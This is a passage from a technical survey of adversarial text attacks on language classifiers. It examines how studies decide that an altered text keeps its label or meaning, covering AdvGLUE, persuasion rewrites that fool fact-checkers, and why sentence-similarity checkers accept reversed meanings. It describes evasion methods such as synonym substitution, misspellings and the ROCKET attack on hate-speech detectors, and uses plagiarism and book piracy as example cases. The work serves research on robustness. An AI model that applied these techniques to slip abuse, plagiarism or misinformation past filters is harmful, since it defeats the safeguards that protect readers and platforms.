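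In other tasks, the label depends on how the text was produced. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written text on abstracts that a language model rewrote to seem human-written. Because a model wrote every version, the correct label remains "AI-written" regardless of wording, and nobody could determine it by reading the text. The label would become debatable only if a person did the rewriting.

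The researchers still checked the meaning by having GPT-5.5 score the rewrites of 100 abstracts for invented and missing information. This check shows that the rewritten abstract would still be useful to someone who wanted to pass it off as their own, but it does not ensure that the label stays correct. For detection tasks, the label should therefore come from a record of who or what wrote the text, and preserving the meaning should be a separate requirement.

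### Fact-checking

A fact-checking system compares a claim with evidence and labels it true or false. If the evidence stays fixed, two claims that mean exactly the same thing have the same correct label. But an edit can also turn a false claim into a different false claim, which preserves the label and changes the meaning. Researchers disagree about whether the result should count as a valid adversarial example.

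Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, take the stricter view that a rewritten false claim must remain false for the same reason. Their example is the claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, when the evidence gives 2007. One language model rewrote the claim with the correct year and added a rumour that filming took place in 2005. Another attributed the 2010 date to insider reports. Both versions changed the system's verdict, but only the second kept the original falsehood. (A very strict reader could object that it merely describes what the reports indicated.)

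Cen and colleagues require the rewrite x′ to imply the original claim x, though x′ may also add material. This guarantees that false claims keep their label, because evidence that refutes x also refutes any x′ that implies it. For true claims to keep their label, x must instead imply x′. For example, if a film was made in 2007, loosening "The film was made in 2007" to "The film was made this century" keeps the claim true, but the same change to "The film was made in 2010" makes a false claim true.

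The experiments used only false claims, and removing or weakening details in a false claim can remove the falsehood. When the language model Mistral-7B changed claims in this way, 294 of 375 got past one fact-checking system. Only one of those 294 still contained the original falsehood, according to a program that matched human judgments on 87.5% of a sample.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, require only that the label stays the same. They had a language model rewrite claims with persuasion techniques, which often change the emphasis or drop details. One false claim became "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The rewrite was still false, but its automatic similarity score against the original was 0.45. A minimum similarity requirement would have removed many such examples.

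Preserving the label is enough to test whether a system judges claims correctly, since calling any false claim true is an error. The stricter constraint of preserving the meaning suits tests of whether the system can be made to accept a particular false claim.

The choice between preserving the label and preserving the meaning affects the main results. The most effective technique in the persuasion study was vague wording, such as "approximately one and a half months" for "50 days". On FEVER, a collection of claims, a system labelled 38% of the false claims true after they were reworded this way, even though it had the evidence. The technique kept the label in 28 of the 30 rewrites that Leite and colleagues checked. The test in *AtomEval* would probably reject many of these rewrites, because it checks for lost dates and quantities.

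### Checking 690 rewritten claims by hand

In the persuasion study, from January 2026, Leite and colleagues started with 23 techniques, including slogans, appeals to authority and name-calling. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to use these techniques to rewrite claims from FEVER and a similar collection without changing the facts. They then drew 30 rewrites per technique, 690 in total, from both collections and from both true and false claims.

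A trained annotator read each rewrite next to the evidence, identified its central factual assertion and chose "true", "false" or "not enough information". The annotator did not see the original claim, because seeing it might have influenced the verdict. A rewrite counted as preserving the label only if the verdict matched the original one, and "not enough information" counted as a failure.

Leite and colleagues dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label in at most 80% of cases. The appeal to fear preserved it least often, in 2 of 30 cases. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages for each technique.

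| Techniques | Rewrites checked | Label preserved | Label reversed | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kept | 450 | 406 (90.22%) | 7 (1.56%) | 37 (8.22%) |
| 8 dropped | 240 | 99 (41.25%) | 8 (3.33%) | 133 (55.42%) |
| All 23 | 690 | 505 (73.19%) | 15 (2.17%) | 170 (24.64%) |

Outright reversals were rare among the kept techniques, at under 1.5% in the study's text and 1.56% in its table. Most failures were claims that the evidence could no longer settle. Excluding those claims would have raised the preservation rate from 90% to 98%. Counting them as failures was right, because the systems under attack could answer only "true" or "false", and neither is correct for an unverifiable claim.

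The 90.22% is probably slightly too high, because the study used the same verdicts to choose which techniques to keep. Each technique had only 30 rewrites, so a single verdict could decide whether it was kept. Name-calling was kept with 25 labels preserved, while the appeal to time was dropped with 24. Only one annotator judged each claim, so the study also cannot show how often annotators would have disagreed.

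Dropping whole techniques left individual failures among the other fifteen. On FEVER, one system with access to the evidence fell from 94.3% to 76.4% accuracy when the attacker picked a technique at random. If a tenth of the rewrites no longer fit their original label, those rewrites could account for up to about ten points of the 18-point drop.

The study's most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy to 16.4%, is less reliable because the attacker could try all fifteen rewrites of a claim and use the most damaging one. If each rewrite independently has a 10% chance of no longer fitting the original label, about 79% of claims will have at least one invalid rewrite. The attacker is then likely to pick an invalid one.

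### Borderline texts

Annotators can disagree about the label of x even before it is edited. Suppose three of five annotators call a review negative, and after a harmless edit three of five call it positive. The majority label has changed because one person switched sides. Conversely, if all five call x negative but only three say the same of x′, the majority label stays the same even though the edit has made the review ambiguous.

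An edit can also weaken a sentiment without reversing it. If "a terrible film" becomes "a disappointing film", the label stays negative on a two-point scale but may move up a point on a five-point scale. The edit would be invalid on either scale under a strict requirement to preserve meaning.

Attempts to avoid reversing a text's sentiment can produce more ambiguous texts. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* lowered its generator's target from reviews the classifier would score as 100% positive to ones it would score as 60% positive and 40% negative, so that negative reviews would not become plainly positive. This discourages complete reversals, but it steers the generator towards reviews whose sentiment people may also find hard to judge.

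Researchers have three main ways to deal with disagreement:

- **Majority label.** This keeps almost every text but treats a vote of three to two like a unanimous one. It works best when disagreement is rare, as in *EST-PRM* (2026), which altered step-by-step solutions to maths problems and had three experts check 500 of them.
- **Unanimous label.** The labels are more reliable, but the surviving texts are the easy ones. The rule also becomes harsher with every added annotator. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five will agree on the correct label for only 59% of texts.
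- **Exclusion.** Researchers drop texts on which too few annotators agree, or which annotators mark as unclear. This avoids forcing a label on an ambiguous text, but it can hide how many ambiguous texts an attack produces unless the researchers report the number.

Whichever rule they choose, it makes sense to apply it to both x and x′. Otherwise, a disagreement that already existed about x will look as if the edit caused it.

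### What people rejected in AdvGLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran automatic attacks on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Five crowdworkers then labeled each altered text that passed some automatic filters. A text entered the benchmark, AdvGLUE, only if at least four workers gave it the same label as the original.

The paper's summary says that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Its detailed figures do not support this, because automatic filters removed most of the examples before anyone read them. Out of every 1,000 film reviews that had fooled a model after word-level edits, on average:

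- 615 dropped out because they did not fool the other models as well
- 160 dropped out because the attack had changed more than 15% of the words
- 81 dropped out because fewer than four workers agreed
- 39 dropped out because the workers agreed on a different label
- 104 or so remained.

A text's failure to fool a second model has no bearing on whether it is valid. Only about 225 of the 1,000 reviews reached the workers, who rejected 53% of them. On the other four tasks, workers rejected between 58% and 71%. These rates are still very high, and they varied with the type of edit. For film reviews, workers rejected 63% of the texts from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which introduces typing errors.

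Some of the rejections would have happened without any edit. On unaltered texts, individual workers matched the official label 89.2% of the time for film reviews and 80.4% for MNLI, one of the inference tasks. If their mistakes were independent, the four-out-of-five rule would reject about 9% of unaltered reviews and 25% of unaltered MNLI pairs. But the edits did make the reviews more ambiguous. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.74 for unaltered reviews to 0.26 for altered ones.

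The filter also missed some mistakes. In one published example, the model must decide whether two questions are equivalent. The first was about learning MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and the second at 24, so the correct label was "not equivalent". The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean almost the same thing, but the benchmark still counts the answer "equivalent" as an error.

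AdvGLUE's rejection rates are much higher than the persuasion study's 10%, partly because its annotators saw only texts that had already fooled several models. Leite and colleagues sampled rewrites whether or not they had fooled a model. An edit that changes the correct label usually changes an accurate model's prediction too, so invalid texts are more common among apparent successes than among altered texts in general. The persuasion study's 90.22% therefore can't be read as the share of its successful attacks that were valid.

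## Grammar, amount of change and suspicion

AdvGLUE's 15% limit on changed words is a constraint on the form of x′. Morris and colleagues distinguish three such constraints, which they call grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion.

Grammaticality means that x′ contains no grammatical errors that x did not have. Overlap means that x′ shares most of its characters or words with x, which in practice limits the edits. Non-suspicion means that a reader of x′ would not guess that anyone had altered it.

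Morris and colleagues illustrate each of these three constraints with a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it. A fourth version violates the constraint on meaning. The edit counts in the table are Levenshtein distances from the original line.

| Altered line | Constraint violated | Edits | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" | Grammaticality | 1 | Yes |
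| "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" | Overlap | 9 | Yes, once deciphered |
| "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" | Non-suspicion | 10 | Yes |
| "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" | Meaning | 4 | No |

The third line is suspicious because Shakespeare never used "gonna", a word first recorded in 1806. However, suspicion depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence can look normal in a kindergartner's homework but odd in an academic paper.

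All three constraints are independent of meaning. The "winter's day" line is grammatical, needs only four edits and would look genuine to anyone who doesn't know the poem, but its meaning is different. A patient reader can still recover the question from the garbled line, even though it violates all three constraints (Morris and colleagues list it only under overlap). Overlap is also a poor guide to suspicion, since a limit of nine edits would accept the garbled line and reject the one with "gonna".

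### What each family of attacks aims for

The next table follows the classification by Morris and colleagues. "Yes" means that attacks of that kind aim to meet the constraint.

| Family of attacks | Meaning | Grammaticality | Overlap | Non-suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym substitution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word insertion or removal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
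| Paraphrase | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Character edits do not preserve grammaticality because they deliberately misspell words and rely on readers to mentally correct them. A few misspellings may pass as ordinary typing errors, but a large number will not. Paraphrasing may not preserve overlap, since a good paraphrase can share few words with the original.

An attack can aim for a constraint without enforcing it. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists what 16 published attacks check, and none of the attacks runs a grammar checker. PWWS, a synonym substitution attack, has no constraint except a ban on replacing very common words. TextFooler requires each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, but it turned "a grating, emaciated flick" into "a grates, lanky flick". TextAttack's documentation has categories for constraints on meaning, grammaticality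 and overlap, but none for non-suspicion.

Overlap is the easiest of the three to enforce because a program can count edits or changed words exactly. But it matters a great deal which text each new version is compared with. TextAttack can use either the original text or the version from the previous step. If it uses the previous step, an attack limited to two edits per step could be 20 edits away from the original after ten steps.

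### Measuring grammar

Researchers usually check grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. Morris and colleagues ran it on the original and altered versions of each text, because reviews contain errors before any attack. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

Many of these were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294, and wrong verb forms after words such as "can't" rose from 25 to 328.

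People can report grammatical errors more often than a rule-based checker does. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about short reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. When participants saw both versions, they reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, whereas the rule-based checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. LanguageTool may have missed real errors, or participants may have counted strange word choices as bad grammar.

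Another finding from this survey is doubtful. According to the paper, people were less likely to suspect a text if they saw grammatical errors in it. However, the survey asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, and the analysis may have counted "yes" as a report of an error. That would explain why an attack called CLARE was reported to have the highest share of texts with errors (53.8%) but the lowest share with new errors (16.4%), while another, BERT-Attack, had the lowest share with errors (23.7%) but the highest with new ones (55.4%). If the answers were reversed, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts with errors and 44.6% of those without, as one would expect.

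Some attacks treat grammar as a preference instead of a constraint. *LBA*, the 2026 synonym attack, gives each candidate text a weighted score for similarity, number of changes, grammar and perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text). It can therefore keep a candidate that has a new error but scores well on the other measures. The grammar term also compares the candidate with the attack's current version of the text, which may already contain errors that the original did not.

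### Measuring suspicion

Morris and colleagues tested non-suspicion by mixing original film reviews with reviews altered by TextFooler and asking crowdworkers whether each was real or computer-altered. If the altered reviews had looked untouched, workers would have been right about 50% of the time. They were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with stricter constraints.

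The 69.2% comes from 2,000 guesses:

| | Guessed real | Guessed altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 814 | 186 |
| Altered review | 430 | 570 |

Workers suspected 57% of the altered reviews, but also 19% of the originals. If they suspected the same share of originals in the second test, their accuracy of 58.8% means they suspected about 36% of TFAdjusted's reviews, still almost twice the rate for originals.

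An average over many texts cannot show whether one particular x′ is valid. To judge a single text, Morris and colleagues propose a threshold ε, where x′ is non-suspicious if at most a fraction ε of judges call it altered. They do not recommend a value for ε, but zero would be too strict because people also suspect unaltered text.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy suggest using the suspicion rate for original texts as the target for altered ones. Their participants suspected 21.43% of the original texts and 60.33% of the altered ones, with rates for individual attacks ranging from 46.5% to 68.5%. At these rates, they would classify about 69.5% of texts correctly in an even mix of original and altered texts, almost the same accuracy as in the earlier study. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

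Both studies told readers in advance that some texts were altered. People reading a review for pleasure would probably notice less. Both studies also used short texts. The film reviews averaged 20 words, and the survey's texts had at most 50. Changes may be harder to notice in longer texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which examines attacks on language models that review academic papers, asked readers to pick out the most suspicious paragraph in an altered article. Readers had trouble finding synonym substitutions even though they knew the article contained some.

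### The dispute over imperceptibility

Many researchers hold that a perturbation must go unnoticed to count as adversarial. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this necessary, and *LBA* still includes it in the definition. The requirement comes from work on images. For text, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) replaces it with a limit on some measured distance between x and x′, because imperceptibility is hard to measure.

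Part of the disagreement is over the word "imperceptibility". *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses it for both ideas that replaced the image definition, calling them visual and semantic imperceptibility. The change in the "gonna" line is imperceptible only in the semantic sense. An attack that checks only for similar meaning therefore doesn't ensure that readers won't notice the change.

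Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy defend the requirement on practical grounds, since phishing e-mails and fake news have to get past a filter and then deceive a person. A phishing e-mail that passes the filter does not help the attacker if its odd vocabulary puts the recipient off. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had similarly considered examples with misspellings or broken syntax acceptable only for training more robust models, because people and grammar checkers easily catch such errors.

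Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, started from what attackers want. They described five sets of rules an attacker might face:

- The change must be undetectable even next to the original.
- The change may be obvious but must preserve the content.
- The input may be anything that looks genuine.
- The input may be anything that carries a required content, such as an advertisement in spam.
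- The input may be anything at all.

They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to follow the first rule, and found no compelling case. A less noticeable change can help, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make a small change can make a larger one. In one of their scenarios, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to evade a copyright filter. The viewers can see the cropping and don't care, because they want the attack to work.

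They also argued that whether people notice a change depends on how much time they have and whether they are looking for one. On this view, no fixed distance between x and x′ can define an imperceptible change.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that changes to adversarial text can be noticeable. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still be understood, so it doesn't matter if the post looks odd. They compared two altered versions of an offensive message about a toaster. The PWWS attack replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and made the rest nearly unintelligible. The other version imitated real users by putting a space inside the swear word and adding "peace peace peace" at the end.

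They accordingly ranked fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries as an attacker's main goals, with small changes and good text quality as secondary ones. They then built an attack called ROCKET from simple tricks such as misspelling words and adding distracting ones. The table shows results against a BERT hate-speech detector that returned only its decisions. Human annotators scored how well the successful examples kept the harmful meaning, with a maximum score of 2.

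| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

ROCKET easily beat the other attacks here, but it also broke grammar more severely. Its texts still had better perplexity scores, perhaps because language models are trained on so much informal writing. Perplexity is therefore a poor substitute for a grammar check. ROCKET's advantage did not extend to two collections of spam e-mail, where none of the attacks succeeded more than 6.5% of the time.

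The two camps disagree about which attacks are realistic. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) classed synonym substitution as realistic and character edits as unrealistic. They judged realism partly by whether the altered text would withstand human inspection. Chen, Gao and colleagues looked instead at what attackers do. They considered character edits more realistic because actual abusers use them, whereas few would run a synonym search that needs hundreds of queries.

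The positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Chen, Gao and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy accept that the right criteria depend on the use case. Newer work on content moderation also uses criteria that fit the attacker's purpose. For example, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) keeps a way of disguising text only if people recognise the content at least 80% of the time.

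### A plagiarised essay and a pirated book

Morris and colleagues mention two cases that show why a single rule isn't enough. In the first, a student copies a passage and alters it until a plagiarism checker accepts it. A teacher will then read the essay, so it has to be grammatical and show no signs of tampering. An attack that produced "a grates, lanky flick" would get past the checker but not the teacher, so a definition without non-suspicion would wrongly count it as a success.

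Even so, the teacher has probably never seen the original passage, so x′ does not have to be indistinguishable from x. A limit on edits would make the student easier to catch, because plagiarism checkers look for shared wording. The student needs x′ to be non-suspicious while sharing as little wording with x as possible.

In the second case, someone alters the text of a copyrighted book so that a filter no longer recognises it, then distributes it as a PDF. Readers know that the text is altered and accept this as long as the meaning stays the same and the stray symbols and misspellings don't make it tiresome to read. If the definition required the changes to go unnoticed, this attack would not count, even though it got the book past the filter and to its readers.

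## Measuring meaning preservation by machine

A plagiarised essay and a pirated book both have to keep the meaning of the original. Synonym substitution attacks leave this check to a program, which usually works in the following order, though some attacks skip a step:

1. It lists candidate replacements for a word, taken from a dictionary, from word vectors or from a language model.
2. It drops every candidate whose vector is not similar enough to the original word's vector.
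3. It puts a remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the original, using a sentence encoder and another minimum similarity.

### Candidate words

The PWWS attack takes its candidate substitutes from WordNet, a database that gives each English word a separate set of synonyms for each of its senses. PWWS merges these sets, so it can pick a synonym for the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of the review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only synonym for that sense is "commend". But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, so PWWS may produce "I highly urge it".

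TextFooler and GeneticAttack replace a word with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Other attacks use BERT to predict which words would fit in the same place. This is more likely to change the meaning, because "bad" fits into "This movie is so ___" as well as "good" does.

Chiang and Lee measured how many candidate replacements are real synonyms. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked, used each method to generate 30 candidates for each replaced word, and sorted the candidates by type with WordNet. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

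| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

For "private", in a headline about a private space team, the neighbouring vectors included "camera", "clandestine" and "soldier".

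The later checks did not remove many of these words. In successful attacks on BERT, only 0.8% of TextFooler's substitutions were synonyms in the right sense, compared with 0.9% for BAE, which takes its candidates from BERT. PWWS did better because it starts from a dictionary, but about three quarters of its substitutions had the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee report its share of right-sense synonyms as 20.2% in their text, but the breakdown in their appendix gives 16.2%.

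These figures probably make the attacks look somewhat worse than they are. A word can be a fair substitute without being a WordNet synonym, as when TextFooler changed "cardiovascular problems" to "cardiovascular woes". A program also predicted the sense of each original word, and a wrong prediction would misclassify a good synonym. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the large group of other words. Still, many of the published examples are plainly wrong. In the same news item, "arthritis patients in Singapore" became "bursitis patients in Malaysia".

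### Minimum similarity between words

Attacks state the minimum for word vectors either as a cosine or as a distance. If u and v are vectors of length 1, the two are interchangeable, as Morris and colleagues prove:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

GeneticAttack's minimum cosine of 0.75 is therefore the same as a maximum squared distance of 0.5.

Chiang and Lee tested how well a minimum cosine similarity separates synonyms with the right sense from other kinds of substitution. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

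| Substitution to be filtered out | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym with the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other form of the same word | 0.433 |

The embedding space was built to keep antonyms apart, so a minimum similarity removes them easily. Substitutes that match the wrong sense of a word are hard to remove because each word has only one vector for all its senses, so "urge" is equally close to "recommend" in every sentence. Similarity is worse than guessing at separating other forms of a word from synonyms. "Recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is, so raising the minimum removes the synonym first.

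### Minimum similarity between sentences

A sentence encoder processes context, so it could in principle detect a word used in the wrong sense. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which many attacks rely on, failed to do so in an example from *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022). Replacing "good" with "tasty" in "This movie is so good" gave a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original sentence, although "tasty" can replace "good" only when the subject is food. Replacing "good" with "bad" gave 0.90.

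Chiang and Lee give TextFooler's minimum sentence similarity as 0.878, so both versions would pass. A higher minimum would not solve the problem, because any value that rejects "bad" also rejects "tasty", which is still praise. In TextFooler, the check on word vectors should reject "bad" earlier. An attack that takes its candidates from BERT and checks only sentence similarity lacks this protection.

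Herel and colleagues blame the encoders' training. Much of that training is predicting text from its surroundings, which gives opposites similar vectors, as in ordinary word embeddings. Changing one word also has little effect on the vector of a long text, so TextFooler compares only the 15 words around each substitution.

Even with this window, USE did poorly at separating good substitutions from bad ones. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item, using one type of substitute at a time. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored almost the same as synonyms for the right sense. When the substitutes were random common words, the similarity still stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Two encoders trained on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity did better with antonyms, but at least one of them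 still failed to distinguish right senses from wrong ones.

Like a limit on edits, a minimum similarity is weaker if the attack compares each new version with the previous one, as BAE does, rather than with the original. With a minimum of 0.9, the similarity between the original and the text after two steps can be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62.

The minimums are hard to compare between papers. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* gives TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, not 0.878. Both numbers may describe the same setting, because an angle of 0.5 radians has a cosine of 0.878.

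### Fitting the minimums to human ratings

In 2020, Morris and colleagues used human ratings to test whether the checks worked. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and showed each one beside its original to ten crowdworkers. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which means "agree".

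TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. But the workers disagreed a lot, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer for an example.

Morris and colleagues then chose new minimums from human ratings. They first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum for words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. Keeping the word minimum at 0.9, they generated examples at sentence minimums from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 examples at each level. They chose 0.98, where the average answer was "agree".

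The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search method with the new minimums and rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new grammatical error. Morris and colleagues measured sentence similarity with a BERT encoder, although Chiang and Lee list USE for this attack. This matters because a minimum fitted to one encoder may not suit another.

The stricter attack raised the average rating from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDb reviews and from 3.37 to 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes. On Yelp, a collection of business reviews, it rose from 3.05 to 3.94, still just below the threshold. The attack's success rate against BERT fell sharply on these three collections and on two sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. The lower rows of the table show the results when Morris and colleagues removed one of TFAdjusted's constraints at a time.

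| Attack | IMDb | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| … without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| … without the sentence minimum | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| … without the word minimum | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

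The word minimum blocked by far the most attacks. Without it, TFAdjusted did slightly better on IMDb than TextFooler, even with a sentence minimum of 0.98. But this part of the experiment only counted blocked attacks, and a constraint can block attacks by rejecting valid texts as well as invalid ones. Nobody rated the examples from the partial versions, so the results don't show which constraint is best at removing invalid texts.

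The fall in success also overstates how many of TextFooler's examples were invalid. Morris and colleagues published ten randomly chosen attempts on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, of which TextFooler succeeded in nine and TFAdjusted in one. Some of the lost examples were invalid, such as one in which TextFooler had changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which turns criticism into something close to praise. In another, TextFooler had changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". This change arguably keeps the verdict, yet BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. TFAdjusted found no error for that review.

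Morris and colleagues also added each attack's examples to BERT's training data. TextFooler's 7,382 examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's 825 raised it slightly. Wrong labels among TextFooler's examples could explain this, but so could the difference in the number of examples. Neither set made the model significantly harder to attack.

Chiang and Lee noticed that many of TFAdjusted's substitutions only change a word's form. "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted", and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". This would be expected, since a high minimum similarity favours other forms of a word over synonyms. TFAdjusted's grammar checker, LanguageTool, should have caught such errors, so Chiang and Lee tested it on 1,039 sentences in which it had found none. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported an average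 of 0.97 errors. TFAdjusted's official rate of new grammatical errors, 0%, therefore covers only the errors that LanguageTool can detect.

### Examples that fool the checker

The program accepts x′ when S(x, x′) ≥ ε, where S is the model that measures similarity and ε is the minimum score. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* uses the term "second-order adversarial examples" for texts that pass this check even though their meaning has changed. They are adversarial examples for the similarity check, regardless of how the classifier labels them.

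The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", the model correctly predicted that "Two men are sitting down" follows. An attack then changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model classified the pair as a contradiction. This new prediction is reasonable because the attack changed the sentence's meaning. But USE gave the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack that requires a similarity of at least 0.9 would count the prediction as a classifier error.

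As with AdvGLUE, invalid texts are over-represented among apparent successes, and even a fairly accurate checker may leave many of them in. Imagine an attack that produces 1,000 altered reviews, of which 900 keep their verdict and 100 reverse it:

- The classifier wrongly changes its label for 2% of the 900 harmless versions, or 18 texts.
- It correctly changes its label for 90% of the 100 reversals, or 90 texts.
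- The checker approves 95% of harmless versions and 20% of reversals, which leaves about 17 of the 18 and 18 of the 90.

About half of the reported successes are invalid, although the checker was right about most texts of both kinds. The invalid share rises if the classifier is more accurate. If the classifier mislabels only 0.5% of the harmless versions, about 4 genuine errors remain alongside the same 18 reversals, so around 80% of the successes are invalid.

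A search also gives the checker many chances to make a mistake, much like choosing among fifteen rewrites in the persuasion study. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates for each word. If all 50 are bad and the checker has an independent 1% chance of approving each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. An attack that stops at its first success does not search for a better one.

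*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* measured how easily a checker can be fooled. Its attack replaced at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the checker's similarity score above the threshold ε. The paper varied ε, plotted this attack's success rate against that of an ordinary synonym attack, and used the area under the curve as a score from 0 to 1. A high score means that the checker accepts many synonym attacks before it accepts many antonym attacks.

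USE scored between 0.383 and 0.730 on nine combinations of classifier and dataset. BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using vectors that depend on context, scored between 0.290 and 0.590 and was lower than USE on all nine. But on a fixed set of sentences altered with synonyms and antonyms, BERTScore did better than USE, scoring 0.710 to 0.635 on a similar scale. The test on fixed examples therefore did not predict which checker would do better against a search. The paper suggests that BERTScore may be better at judging changes of one or two words, whereas the search had to change at least three.

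At any given minimum, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. The paper infers that most reported adversarial examples are probably real errors by the classifier. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because requiring three antonyms makes the antonym attack much harder, and some successful synonym attacks may have used synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, which no one checked.

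### Newer embedding models

Developers have released much stronger encoders since these studies, but encoders can still rate sentences with opposite meanings as very similar. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses the encoder SONAR to compare two versions of a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. When one of the sentences was negated, the similarity rose to 0.98. A minimum similarity of 0.98 would therefore accept the reversal and reject the near-paraphrase. This is only one example, but *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same problem in short sentences such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". It proposes further training on contrasting sentences generated by a language model to address the problem.

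Automatic checks can also miss changes to names and numbers. In one news item from Chiang and Lee's study, TextFooler changed a prize of 10 million to 10 billion and a "manned rocket" to a "desolate bomb".

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested five commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Voyage on long documents. They expected a good measure to rate a document as most similar to a copy with surface noise (such as missing letters), less similar to its summary, and least similar to a copy with shuffled sentences or words. The models scored between 0.011 and 0.319 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a simple measure based on character edits scored 0.333.

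These scores provide little evidence about reversed meanings, because the paper mentions negation and factual changes but lists only shuffling in its detailed method. The expected ranking is also debatable, since a news article with its sentences shuffled still contains facts that a summary leaves out. The clearer lesson is that an encoder that reacts strongly to typing errors such as missing letters may reject character edits that any reader could understand.

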